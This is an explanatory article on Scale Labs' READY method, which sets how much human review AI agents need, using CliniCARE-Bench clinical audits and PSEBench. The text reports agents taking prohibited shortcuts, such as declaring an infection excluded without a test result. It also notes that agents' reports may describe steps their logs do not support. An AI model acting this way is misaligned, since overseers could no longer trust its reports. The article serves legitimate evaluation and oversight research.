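# READY: Scale Labs' benchmark for deploying AI agents in enterprises

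## The work being tested and what counts as success

READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, is a method for working out how much human review an AI agent needs before an organisation can rely on its results. Scale Labs, the research arm of the AI company Scale AI, introduced it in September 2026. The method applies to agent systems, meaning a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and carry out work in many steps. Many benchmarks score such a system working alone. READY instead estimates how reliable the system and a human reviewer are together, and looks for the cheapest way of dividing the cases between them that meets a reliability target set by the organisation.

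It chooses that division using one half of the test cases, the development half, and checks it on the other, the held-out half. The result is a deployment profile, which gives the reliability, the share of cases a person reviews, the cost and the underlying assumptions for one agent system on one kind of work. In a clinical study, the team behind READY applied the method to 16 agent systems, each of which audited the same 750 cases drawn from patient records.

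Each reliability figure in READY applies to one kind of work, so before measuring anything, an organisation has to define that work and when a piece of it counts as properly done. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a workflow as a reusable type of work, such as auditing patient records against a clinical rule, together with the tools, data and systems an agent may use to do it. A case is one instance of that work. In the audit example, it consists of a question about a particular patient, that patient's record and a reference answer that the agent does not see. The execution record, which the paper calls a "trajectory", holds everything observable from one run of an agent on one case, including the finished report, each tool call, the data returned, any human intervention and the resources used. It does not include the model's private reasoning.

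Two functions turn the record into a judgement. The evaluator, $g$, takes the record $Z_i$ of case $i$ and produces a list of measurements $\mathbf{q}_i$: whether the verdict was right, whether the cited evidence supports it, whether the agent followed the required steps. The success criterion, $\phi$, takes that list and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure:

$$Z_i \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; \mathbf{q}_i \;\xrightarrow{\;\phi\;}\; u_i \in \{0,1\}$$

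Reliability is the expected value of $u$ over the population of cases. Because $u$ is either 0 or 1, reliability is the probability that a randomly drawn case ends in success.

READY keeps its yes-or-no criterion for success separate from its list of measurements, whereas many benchmarks return a single score. A blended score of 0.82 is not a probability. It could come from an agent that does every case slightly badly or from one that does four fifths of its cases perfectly and botches the rest, and a manager deciding how much to check would want to know which. The criterion gives READY a success rate to compare with a target, and the measurements help explain why cases fail. Keeping them separate also lets organisations with different standards apply their own criteria to the same saved runs. For example, one hospital might consider only the verdict, while another also requires sound procedure.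 Each must fix its criterion before looking at the results, since otherwise it could pick the one that its favourite agent happens to pass.

### CliniCARE-Bench

The READY paper reports results for only one workflow, retrospective clinical audit, in which past patient records are checked against a clinical standard. The cases come from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published a month earlier by a largely overlapping team. Its 25 scenarios cover 14 medical specialties. Each scenario is a reusable audit question with its decision rules and has 30 patients, which makes 750 cases in total. In one scenario, an auditor checks whether a stroke patient was treated within the recommended time; in another, whether the drugs on a discharge list match what the patient was taking at home.

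The patient records are real and come from MIMIC-IV, a de-identified research database from a single academic medical centre, with 364,627 patients, 546,028 hospital admissions and about 331,000 discharge summaries. The agent gets no summary of the patient and has to retrieve parts of the chart, such as laboratory results, notes, medications or imaging, with tools that cover one patient at a time. It also has a sandbox for calculations, a capped read-only database query for data the other tools don't cover, and a library of clinical policies and guidelines. All 25 scenarios share that library, so the agent has to work out which document applies to the question. The software logs every call, and a reviewer can replay it.

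The policy library matters less than one would expect. Removing it changed the accuracy of five systems by between −4.7 and +2.7 percentage points on a subset of 148 cases, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Either the models already know the guidelines or the questions include enough of the rule for the models to answer without the library.

An agent can answer Yes, No, Lack of Data or Medically Ambiguous. The last two are for indeterminate questions. Lack of Data means the record does not contain what is needed to decide, and Medically Ambiguous means the evidence is there but does not support a single defensible reading. Either of these verdicts can be the correct answer to a case, and giving one is different from sending the case to a human reviewer.

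| Reference verdict | Share | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 46.9% | 352 |
| No | 33.1% | 248 |
| Lack of Data (indeterminate) | 16.4% | 123 |
| Medically Ambiguous (indeterminate) | 3.6% | 27 |

An agent that answered Yes to every question would score 46.9%, and one that never called a question undecidable could score at most 80%. The benchmark's team tested 16 agent systems, which scored between 65.3% and 76.1%.

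The READY paper describes this mix as the natural distribution of the cohort, which is true only in the sense that nobody rebalanced the cases after the reference verdicts came in. The benchmark's team had already picked the 30 patients in each scenario to spread them over likely Yes, likely No and likely indeterminate cases, and the CliniCARE-Bench paper warns against reading the result as clinical prevalence. READY's definition of reliability assumes that cases are drawn at random from the work an organisation actually does. A hospital whose audits mostly have clear answers would probably see better figures from the same agents, because agents do worst on the indeterminate cases.

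Treating the benchmark as one workflow raises a similar difficulty. Average accuracy across the 16 systems ranges from 37.1% on a pneumonia severity score to 91.7% on whether end-of-life care matched the patient's documented wishes, and the clinical study's reliability figures average over this whole range. A hospital that wanted an agent only for the pneumonia audit would be badly misled by the overall figure, and the 30 cases in that scenario are too few to support a separate one.

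### Where the reference answers come from

Every number in the study depends on the 750 reference verdicts. Clinicians wrote the rules but not most of the verdicts. They drafted the scenarios, and two clinicians then independently vetted each one, confirming that the question resembled real chart review and revising the thresholds, time windows and exclusions. They also marked whether each rule came from a named guideline, established clinical knowledge or a choice made for the benchmark.

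Three AI systems then each applied the full decision rules to every case: Claude Code running Opus 4.8, Codex running GPT-5.5 and Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The systems under test, by contrast, get only the question. The majority verdict of the three became the reference. All three agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. They gave three different verdicts on the remaining 11, which clinicians decided.

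To check the reference verdicts, Chatrath and colleagues showed clinicians a sample of 75 cases, three per scenario. The clinicians matched the reference verdict on 64 of the 70 cases that had a majority verdict, or 91%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.87. The clinicians agreed with the reference verdict in all 46 cases where the three AI systems had been unanimous and in 18 of the 24 where the systems had split. Split cases were overrepresented in the sample, so weighting these two rates by the full benchmark's counts raises agreement to about 94%. At that rate, a clinician would reject roughly 46 of the benchmark's reference verdicts.

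That estimate is probably optimistic. The clinicians judged only the evidence presented in the three AI reports, with the model names hidden, and did not open the patient's chart. The benchmark's team chose this so that the clinicians could spend their time on medical judgement instead of database searching, and it acknowledges that the review is not truly independent. If all three systems overlooked the same laboratory result, a clinician reading their reports had no way to notice. The sample is also small enough that perfect agreement on 46 unanimous cases is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 6%.

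Two clinicians who separately reviewed the same 25 cases gave the same verdict 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69. The reference verdict agreed better with each clinician (kappas of 0.87 and 0.81) than they did with each other. The team takes this as support for the reference. It is some support, but both clinicians were reading the same AI reports that had been used to produce the reference.

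Another concern is that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped set the answers and are also among the 16 systems tested. GPT-5.5 came first with 76.1%, ahead of its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 73.2%. That lead could come from having helped set the answers, or from ordinary noise on 750 cases. The team points out that GPT-5.5's vote was redundant on the 556 unanimous cases, so any bias from its vote could affect only the other quarter of the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped set the answers but finished in the middle of the field.

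### A kidney-injury case

In one of the 25 scenarios, the task is to determine whether intensive care patients who had a CT scan developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after it. The evidence is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Under guidelines from KDIGO, an international body that publishes kidney guidance, a patient counts as having kidney injury if any creatinine reading in that window is at least 0.3 mg/dL above their baseline or at least 1.5 times the baseline.

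Most of the work is in applying that threshold. The baseline is the lowest reading from 3 to 12 months before admission. If there is none, the agent uses the reading at admission, and if that is missing too, an estimate for patients with documented chronic kidney disease. One qualifying reading is enough for a Yes, but a No needs at least two readings in the window, because a single normal value could have missed the peak. With no baseline, too few readings or no way to establish when the scan took place, the correct verdict is Lack of Data. For a patient on long-term dialysis, it is Medically Ambiguous, because the creatinine level is then a poor measure of how well the patient's own kidneys work.

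In an invented example, a patient's lowest creatinine in the months before admission was 0.9 mg/dL, and the reading at admission was 1.1. A doctor orders the CT at 08:00 and the scan takes place at 15:00. The readings at 6, 30 and 44 hours after the scan are 1.0, 1.3 and 1.1. The patient is not on dialysis. The threshold is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the 30-hour reading of 1.3 exceeds it, so the verdict is Yes.

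An agent that took the admission reading as the baseline would set the threshold at 1.4 and wrongly answer No. Other mistakes would still lead to the correct answer for this invented patient, so an accuracy score would give the agent full marks. For example, an agent might never look at creatinine and answer Yes because it found a billing code for acute kidney injury among the discharge diagnoses. That code covers the whole admission, so it would be there even if the injury had come a week before the scan. Another agent might start its 48-hour clock at 08:00, when the doctor ordered the scan. This patient's peak would then fall at hour 37 instead of hour 30, which is still inside the window, but a peak 45 hours after the scan would be counted as hour 52 and could produce a wrong No.

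### The stricter criterion

The main analysis in the READY paper uses the simple criterion: $u_i = 1$ if the agent's verdict matches the reference verdict, and 0 otherwise. The paper also defines a stricter version,

$$u_i^{\text{strict}} = 1 \ \text{ only if the verdict matches and the run has no disqualifying process defect.}$$

Clinicians wrote a rubric for each scenario, listing four to nine things an agent must do and three to eight things it must not do. A defect is any breach of a prohibition. Prohibited shortcuts include inferring the outcome from an administrative code alone and treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. A language model, GPT-5.5, marks each run against the rubric using both the report and the log. If the report describes a step that the log does not support, GPT-5.5 goes by the log.

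In the READY paper, Chatrath and colleagues count at least one such defect in 21.9% of the 12,000 runs, with rates from 12.7% for GPT-5.5 to 30.0% for Kimi K2.7 Code. Many of these runs also had the wrong verdict, so the stricter criterion lowers the success rate by less than the defect rate, between 4.5 and 13.1 points depending on the system. The study uses the stricter criterion only as a robustness check, though it considerably increases the amount of human review.

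It is also a more subjective measurement than the verdict, which a program can compare exactly with the reference. When the benchmark's team had five AI judges mark the same runs, the judges disagreed noticeably on 16% of the rubric items. The system with the fewest defects also did the marking, but the five judges gave similar scores in aggregate, which makes gross favouritism unlikely. Even so, readers should not rely heavily on small differences between systems here.

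The stricter criterion also has a gap, as a real case from the benchmark shows. A patient with cirrhosis came in with fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by liver failure. Doctors routinely suspect infection of the fluid in such cases and test for it by drawing some off with a needle. The record doesn't show that anyone did this, so the reference verdict is Lack of Data. Chatrath and colleagues report in the benchmark's paper that 13 of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway. Seven of those said infection had been excluded, which the rubric prohibits without a fluid result.

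Three systems gave the correct verdict, and none of them breached a prohibition, so all three count as successes under the stricter criterion. Yet the judge found no evidence that any of them had carried out even one of the rubric's five required steps. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system to flag that the missing test should have been done, and it breached no prohibition, but it then answered No. The stricter criterion therefore excludes correct answers that an agent reached by breaching a prohibition, but still accepts those with no evidence of the required steps. A hospital that wants a documented investigation would have to add those steps to its own criterion. READY permits this, and the measurements for it already exist.

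### When some failures are worse than others

Even a well-chosen criterion treats all failures alike. Missing a real kidney injury might leave a dangerous practice in place, which is worse than having a quality team spend an hour reading a case that was wrongly flagged. READY has an optional second requirement for workflows where some failures do more harm than others. The organisation assigns each case a loss $L \ge 0$ that reflects how much harm the outcome did, and sets a limit on the losses in the worst cases.

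The measure the paper works out in detail is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which comes from finance. At level $\alpha$ it is the average loss over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of cases. The formula in the paper is written so as to work with a finite sample of $N$ cases:

$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left[\eta + \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(L_i-\eta,\,0)\right]$$

A limit on CVaR can distinguish between systems that are equally reliable. In an invented example, two agent systems, each with its own human reviewers, handle 100 cases each and fail on 10, so both have a reliability of 90%. In system A, every failure causes a loss of 1 unit. In system B, eight failures cause a loss of 1 unit each and two cause a loss of 20 each. With $\alpha = 0.95$, CVaR is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, which here means five cases. For A, all five losses are 1, so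 the CVaR is 1. For B, they are 20, 20, 1, 1 and 1, so the CVaR is 8.6. (The formula gives the same value at $\eta = 1$, since $1 + 38/5 = 8.6$.) If the organisation had set a limit of 5, A would pass and B would fail.

READY requires an upper confidence bound on the CVaR, not just the estimate, to stay under the limit. It calculates this bound by resampling the held-out cases many times. The requirement is hard to meet because so few cases inform the estimate. In a held-out half of 375 cases, the worst 5% is about 19 cases and the worst 1% about 4. Chatrath and colleagues therefore advise reporting "insufficient evidence" when the sample is thin instead of relaxing the limit. Their clinical study sets no CVaR limit. Setting one would first require deciding how bad each kind of error is, since CliniCARE-Bench scores every wrong verdict the same.

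### Expressing a workflow in Inspect AI

None of the definitions above is specific to medicine, and the paper presents READY as an open testbed to which other people can add workflows. READY is a layer on top of Inspect AI, a framework for language-model evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute released in May 2024, and uses it to run the agents. The correspondence for the clinical audit is as follows:

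| In READY | In the clinical audit | In Inspect AI |
|---|---|---|
| Case | One audit question about one patient | Sample |
| Set of cases | The 750 cases | Dataset |
| Agent system | For example, Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | Agent or Solver |
| Environment | Retrieval tools, sandbox, policy library | Tools and sandbox settings |
| Execution record | Report, tool calls, retrieved evidence | Evaluation log |
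| Evaluator | Verdict and process measurements | One or more Scorers |
| Success criterion | Verdict matches the reference | None; READY defines it |

A "task instance", the READY paper's term for a case, can be confused with an Inspect Task, which is a whole dataset bundled with an agent, its scorers and its settings.

Inspect AI records what happened and how the scorers marked it. A separate specification holds the reliability target, the assumed accuracy of the human reviewer and the price of a review, so an organisation that raises its reliability target only has to redo some arithmetic. If it adopts a new success criterion, it can re-mark the saved logs, provided they contain everything the new criterion needs. If it changes the model, the tools or the population of cases, it has to run the agents again.

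A workflow's contributor must supply its cases, its evaluator and success criterion, any signal for choosing which cases go to a person, and a fixed split of the cases into a development half and a held-out half. An independent reviewer then checks, among other things, that the workflow is a recognisable kind of enterprise work and that agents cannot access the hidden answers.

### PSEBench

Alongside CliniCARE-Bench, Scale Labs' *Benchmarks* page lists *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models can decide if a hospital is legally required to notify the state when something goes wrong. Safety experts normally decide this after hospital staff write a report. *PSEBench* contains 5,074 synthetic cases built around Minnesota's list of 29 reportable events.

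They set the right answer before writing each case, whereas the CliniCARE-Bench team started with existing patient records and then had to establish the right answers. Language models drafted and people audited a set of "clause cards", each describing one region of the policy in which every case has the same verdict for the same legal reasons. A card lists the conditions that together settle the verdict and the kinds of fact that make each condition true or false. A model then fills in concrete facts, using the setting of a real incident report published in Japan, and an automated checker compares those facts with the card's conditions. Another model writes the story. A third model extracts the facts from the story without seeing the originals, and the case is discarded if the two sets don't match. About 95% of attempts at ordinary cases were kept.

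There are 3,455 complete cases of this kind. Another 1,362 omit a deciding fact, and the model under test can query a simulated information source for it before answering. The last 257 include all the facts, but the policy does not address the situation or contradicts itself, so the correct verdict is "Uncertain". Two patient-safety experts reviewed 90 cases together and agreed with the intended answer on 87. Because they worked jointly, we don't know how often they would have disagreed with each other. Han and colleagues concede that real incident reports are messier than their synthetic ones.

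They tested 15 models available by June 2026. The table gives verdict accuracy in per cent for six of them.

| Model | Complete | Missing fact | Uncertain | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6 | 92.4 | 65.4 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8 | 91.9 | 66.5 | 94.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.8 | 89.9 | 56.8 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 97.0 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 90.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.4 | 70.0 | 37.7 | 83.7 |
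| MedGemma (27B) | 60.3 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 51.3 |

GPT-5 got more than 90% of cases right overall but almost never recognised an undecidable one, and it declared 72% of those reportable. Undecidable cases make up only 5% of the benchmark, so failing nearly all of them lowered its overall score by less than five points. MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine, asked no questions in 99.7% of the cases with a missing fact. The strong models also had trouble citing the right legal basis for their correct verdicts. The best score on that measure was 74.3 out of 100.

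The READY paper contains no deployment profile for PSEBench, so it does not yet show how much human review any of these models would need to reach a given reliability on this work. One input for such a profile is missing, because a PSEBench answer includes a verdict, the clause it falls under, the legal basis and a rationale, but no stated confidence. The clinical study uses stated confidence to decide which cases a person should look at.

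## Deciding which cases a person reviews, and what that costs

An oversight policy is a rule for when a person steps in. The clinical study uses a simple one. The agent finishes every case and states its confidence in its verdict as a percentage. The organisation sets a cutoff, accepts every verdict at or above it without review, and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

In *Introducing READY*, the announcement of the method, Xue, Chatrath and Zhu consider an agent that scores 80%. They argue that what matters is the other 20%, including whether a person catches the weak answers the agent doesn't flag. Under this policy, a person sees only the cases the agent has doubts about, so no one can catch its confident mistakes.

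### The two formulas

Let $c$ be the share of cases the organisation accepts without review, $a$ the agent's accuracy on those cases, and $a_h$ the probability that a reviewed case ends up correct. A randomly drawn case has a probability $c$ of going through unreviewed, and is then right with probability $a$. Otherwise it goes to the reviewer and is right with probability $a_h$. Adding the two routes gives the reliability of agent and reviewer together:

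$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

Raising the cutoff lowers $c$. It should also raise $a$, because the cases that drop out are the ones the agent was least sure of. Chatrath and colleagues call a signal "monotone" if $a$ never falls as the cutoff rises. A signal can be monotone even if its percentages are badly off. For example, an agent that states 99% confidence when it is right 85% of the time, and 90% when it is right 60% of the time, is overconfident at both levels, but the answers it is more confident in are still more likely to be right.

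The formula uses a fixed reviewer accuracy, $a_h$, which is 0.90 in the main analysis. Cases where an agent's confidence is low may well be harder for people too, so a real reviewer's accuracy could change with the cutoff.

For cost, let $k_m$ be the average cost of running the agent on a case and $k_h$ the cost of one review:

$$C = k_m + k_h(1-c)$$

The organisation pays $k_m$ on every case, including those it sends to a person, because the agent has already done the work by then. If it runs the agent three times and compares the answers to get a better confidence signal, $k_m$ triples.

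READY then picks the cheapest policy that meets the target, which is the cutoff with the lowest $C$ among those with $R \ge Y$. While $k_m$ and $k_h$ stay constant, this is the cutoff with the fewest reviews. Reliability above the target doesn't affect the choice, so if policies with 88% and 95% reliability both meet the target, READY picks the 88% policy even if it is only a cent cheaper.

### One hundred cases

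In a hypothetical example, an agent gets 80 of 100 cases right, a reviewer is right 90% of the time, and the target is 88%.

If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the accepted cases are 80% correct wherever the cutoff is, and $R = 0.8c + 0.9(1-c) = 0.9 - 0.1c$. This reaches 0.88 only when $c$ is 0.2 or less, so a person has to review at least 80 of the 100 cases. Each review raises the chance of a correct result from 80% to 90%, so on average it takes 80 reviews to get the eight more correct cases the organisation needs.

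Now suppose the confidence is informative, and the agent is right on 63 of its 70 most confident cases, or 90%. Its other 17 correct answers are among the remaining 30 cases. If a person reviews those 30 and gets 27 right, the total is 90, which beats the target with fewer than half the reviews. Of the ten remaining errors, seven are in the confident cases that nobody reviewed, and three are the reviewer's.

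The difference is easier to see after rearranging the formula. Write $a_0$ for the agent's accuracy on all cases and $b$ for its accuracy on the cases that go to review:

$$R = a_0 + (1-c)(a_h - b)$$

On average, reviewing a case improves accuracy by the difference between the reviewer's accuracy and the agent's on the cases sent for review. If the agent's confidence doesn't help identify its errors, the gain is $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$. In the informative case, it is $0.9 - 17/30 = 1/3$. If the agent is more accurate than the reviewer on the cases it sends, review lowers accuracy.

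At best, the agent got every reviewed case wrong, so $b = 0$ and nine reviews are enough. With an accuracy of 80%, the number of reviews needed can therefore be anywhere from 9 to 80.

### Does accuracy settle whether to deploy?

The READY paper's central argument is that an agent's score on its own does not tell an organisation whether to deploy it. It has four premises:

1. The organisation needs a certain reliability from agent and reviewer together, and doesn't need the agent to work unattended.
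2. That joint reliability depends on which cases the reviewer sees, as well as on how many the agent gets right.
3. Agents with similar accuracy differ in how well their confidence picks out their mistakes.
4. The resulting difference in review is big enough to affect the decision.

An organisation can rely on joint reliability only when someone can check the result before it takes effect. Retrospective audit allows this because the patients have already left and the report can wait. An agent that answers callers in real time, or makes payments as it goes, leaves no time for that check. Reliability in such work depends almost entirely on the agent's own accuracy, unless a person takes part while the agent is working.

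The formula shows that joint reliability depends on which cases the person reviews, and how much that choice can matter at a given accuracy. The table keeps the 88% target and the 90% reviewer, and gives the number of reviews needed per 100 cases with the best possible signal and with a useless one.

| Agent's accuracy | Reviews with a perfect signal | Reviews with a useless signal |
|---|---|---|
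| 60% | 32 | 94 |
| 70% | 20 | 90 |
| 80% | 9 | 80 |
| 85% | 4 | 60 |
| 87% | 2 | 34 |
| 88% | 0 | 0 |

An 87% agent with useless confidence needs 34 reviews, which is more than the 30 that were enough for the 80% agent above. At 88% the range closes, because an agent that already meets the target needs no review at all. Accuracy also settles the matter when an organisation knows that the confidence is useless, since the right-hand column then gives the answer exactly. (A signal that runs backwards, with more errors among the confident cases, would do worse than that column.)

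The paper's main evidence that real agents of similar accuracy differ in this way is a pair of systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, with accuracies of 72.8% and 72.5%. At a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed 39.2% of its cases reviewed and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. As a safety margin, the study sets each cutoff to reach 81% on the development cases, five points above the target. By the formula, if neither agent's confidence had carried any information, reaching 81% would have taken about 48% review for GPT-5.4 and 49% for Sonnet 5. Using confidence therefore reduced review by roughly 9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5.

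Despite that difference, accuracy is still a good guide to how much review a system needs. Across 15 of the 16 systems, the paper's figures give a correlation of about −0.84 between accuracy and review share at the 76% target. This excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which only full review met the selection rule. The three systems that tied for the highest accuracy on the development cases also had the three lowest review shares, although one of them, GLM-5.2, then failed the test on held-out cases. A buyer could draw up a sensible shortlist from accuracy scores alone, and would need READY mainly to choose from that shortlist.

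### Chow's rule, selective classification and learning to defer

The idea of letting a machine pass on the cases it is unsure of goes back to work by C. K. Chow, published in 1970. Chow considered a classifier that can either name a class or reject the case. Say a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs $d$. If the most likely class has probability $p$, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$, so the classifier should reject when

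$$p \le 1-d$$

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in this form for any number of classes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes with $d = 0.2$. The classifier answers if either class has a probability above 0.8, so it treats probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 the same way.

Chow assumed that the classifier knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems it usually doesn't, and cites findings by Fumera and colleagues that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. READY avoids this problem by choosing the cutoff based on how often the agent was actually right above each possible cutoff on the development cases, instead of relying on the stated percentage.

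Selective classification, which El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised in 2010, splits a classifier into a part that predicts and a part that decides whether to use the prediction. The trade-off is between coverage, which is READY's $c$, and the error rate among accepted cases, which is $1-a$. Franc, Průša and Voráček use the same division in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), where one version of the problem assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection. The model doesn't cover what happens to a case after it is rejected.

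Learning to defer takes into account the abilities of the person who receives the case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model that either predicts or hands the case to an expert, and that adapts to the particular expert. If the expert is poor at one type of case, the model should keep more of those cases even when it is unsure. READY's policy in the clinical study cannot adapt to the expert because it trains nothing and applies one cutoff to every case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) chooses both an expert and what extra information to buy for that expert, with a fee for each.

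Similar rules have since appeared for language-model agents. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) weighs the cost of a person's time against the cost of an error, and has the agent escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the two. With invented prices of 20 dollars for a review and 200 for an error, the cutoff is 90%. This is Chow's rule with prices attached, and it takes the person's judgement to be correct by definition. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which is about agents that can hand work to a more senior agent, allows for a senior that makes mistakes. Once the work is finished, the cutoff is

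$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

where $q$ is the senior's reliability, $\gamma$ the cost of escalating and $L$ the cost of an error. At the same invented prices and with $q = 0.9$, the cutoff drops to 80%. The less reliable the reviewer, the fewer cases are worth sending.

READY requires a reliability target, whereas these rules require the price of an error. A target is often more practical, since a hospital can probably agree on "88% of audits correct" sooner than on what a wrong audit costs. But a target also implies a price for an error. Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of being right on the last case that a policy sends to review, the reviewer is right 90% of the time, and a review costs 20 dollars. The review raises the chance of a correct result by 20 percentage points, so the organisation pays 100 dollars for each extra success. The target is therefore too high if an error does 30 dollars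 of damage, and much too low if it does 5,000 dollars. An organisation could calculate this implied price from READY's records and its own review price, but the method does not require it to.

Chatrath and colleagues name three differences from this earlier work. First, READY counts what happens to a case after the agent passes it on. This distinguishes it from selective classification but not from learning to defer, which already counts the expert's mistakes. Second, READY tests the chosen policy on held-out cases, which is a more substantial addition. Third, READY separates an agent's verdict that a case is undecidable from the decision to send the case to a person.

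They tested that separation against a policy that sends every indeterminate verdict to review and applies the confidence cutoff only to the rest. They expected this policy to waste reviewers' time, but it needed slightly less review, 48.9% on average against 53.0%. Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time on the held-out cases, compared with 76% for Yes and No, so reviewing them was reasonable. On this benchmark, ignoring the type of verdict discards useful information, and they accept that a policy using both sources would do better.

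### Review during the work

All of this assumes that a person reviews a case only after the agent has finished it. The agent works through each case once, without help, and the software saves the agent's verdict, its confidence and whether the verdict was right. Moving the cutoff changes who reviews the finished report but not what the agent did, so anyone can test a new policy by re-sorting the saved runs. The study used 12,000 runs to evaluate 496 policies under each of five assumptions about the reviewer, or 2,480 combinations in all, without running an agent again.

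To measure a policy in which a person approves or corrects the agent's work along the way, someone has to run the agent again with that policy in force and a real or simulated person in the loop. If a clinician watching the kidney audit tells the agent a few steps in that it has picked the wrong baseline reading, everything the agent does afterward may change, including which results it looks up, what threshold it calculates, and how confident it is at the end. The saved run only shows what the agent did without the correction.

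Testing ten policies by rerunning the agent on all 375 development cases for each one would take 3,750 runs per system, while replay needs 375. At the $0.92 per run that the benchmark's paper reports for Sonnet 5, that would cost about $3,450 instead of $345, plus the clinicians' pay. Using a simulated clinician would avoid paying real ones, but the result would then depend on how closely the simulation matches a real clinician's behavior.

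The READY paper defines the general problem, in which a policy uses the history so far to choose at each decision point whether to approve, correct or take over. The target and the cost rule stay the same. Inspect AI already has some of the features this requires, such as rules that hold certain tool calls for approval. The paper tests no such policy and leaves that to future work.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* gives one idea of what such a policy could look like. With $T-t$ steps left, each costing $\kappa$, the cutoff becomes

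$$\tau_t = q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\,\kappa}{L}$$

An agent should hand over a little more readily early on, because that saves the cost of the remaining steps. The effect is small if steps are cheap. With 40 steps left at an invented 5 cents each, and the same prices as before, the cutoff rises from 80% to 81%. The formula also compares handing over now only with finishing alone, and leaves out the option of asking later. The better reasons for a person to step in early are probably that correcting one baseline takes less time than checking the whole report, and that some actions cannot be undone. A clinical audit changes nothing until someone accepts it, so the study provides little evidence about agents that delete files or send money.

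### Review share and money

Xue and colleagues list cost as one of the three things READY measures, and the READY paper's abstract includes it in the research question. The result tables report the share of cases that go to review, but they give no costs in money or minutes.

For choosing a cutoff for one agent, that is enough. With constant prices, fewer reviews always means a lower cost. Comparing two agents also requires knowing what each costs to run. If agent A is cheaper to run but needs more review than agent B, A is cheaper overall only when a review costs less than

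$$k_h^{*} = \frac{k_B - k_A}{e_A - e_B}$$

where $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the running costs per case and $e_A$ and $e_B$ the review shares. In an invented example, A costs 1 dollar per case and needs 40% review, while B costs 5 dollars and needs 25%. Both meet the target. The break-even price is $4/0.15$, or about 27 dollars per review.

| Price of one review (invented, US dollars) | A: total per case | B: total per case | Cheaper |
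|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.00 | 7.50 | A |
| 20 | 9.00 | 10.00 | A |
| 40 | 17.00 | 15.00 | B |
| 60 | 25.00 | 20.00 | B |

In the CliniCARE-Bench paper, Chatrath and colleagues report average running costs for the agents in the study of 0.73 dollars per case for GPT-5.4 and 0.92 for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 costs 19 cents more per case but needs review on 9.6 percentage points fewer cases, so it is the cheaper system whenever a review costs more than about 2 dollars. A clinician's review costs more than that, so the READY paper's claim that the two differ substantially in cost holds up, even though the paper doesn't show it.

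The agent with lower running costs is more likely to be cheaper overall when the gap in running costs is wider. GPT-5.4-mini costs 0.20 dollars per case and needs a person to review 49.1% of cases, while GPT-5.5 costs 1.51 dollars and needs review on 21.3%. Their total costs are equal when a review costs about 4.70 dollars, which is just under three minutes of work at a hypothetical wage of 100 dollars an hour. If reviews take longer than that, GPT-5.5 costs less overall. Both agents ran in OpenAI's Codex, which makes their costs easier to compare. The benchmark's paper warns against comparing costs across different agent software without qualification, and that warning applies to GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5. Even so, with a ten-minute review at the same wage, GPT-5.4 would be the cheaper of those two only if the true difference in running costs were more than about 1.60 dollars, instead of 19 cents.

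When reviewers are clinicians, the agent's price hardly matters, and the share of cases reviewed approximates cost fairly well. It does so less well when a review takes seconds. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates the cost of human review in dollars by multiplying review time by the hourly rate, and also assigns a cost to uncaught errors. READY's formulas allow the same calculation.

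The evaluation does not measure how long reviewers take. It uses a constant $k_h$, which assumes that every review takes equally long, whichever agent wrote the report. If checking a GPT-5.4 report took 10 minutes and checking a Sonnet 5 report took a little over 13, because the cases were harder or the evidence was less clearly set out, Sonnet 5's advantage in reviewer time would disappear. Chatrath and colleagues say that READY can use case-by-case costs where they are available, and that future evaluations should measure review time directly.

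The formulas also leave out the cost of having no agent. If a person working alone costs $k_0$ per case, an agent saves money only when $k_m + k_h(1-c) < k_0$. A reviewer who must reopen the patient's chart may take nearly as long as a person doing the audit from scratch. While vetting the scenarios, clinicians estimated how long each of the 25 audits takes by hand, but the benchmark's paper does not include their estimates.

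## Whether an agent's stated confidence reveals its mistakes

Using confidence to choose which cases a person reviews saves work only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In the clinical study, the only sign of doubt is the percentage the agent writes next to the verdict in its report. Chatrath and colleagues found this percentage in 11,992 of the 12,000 runs. Seven reports gave no percentage, and one run produced no report. The study counts those eight runs as 0% confident, so a person reviews them first.

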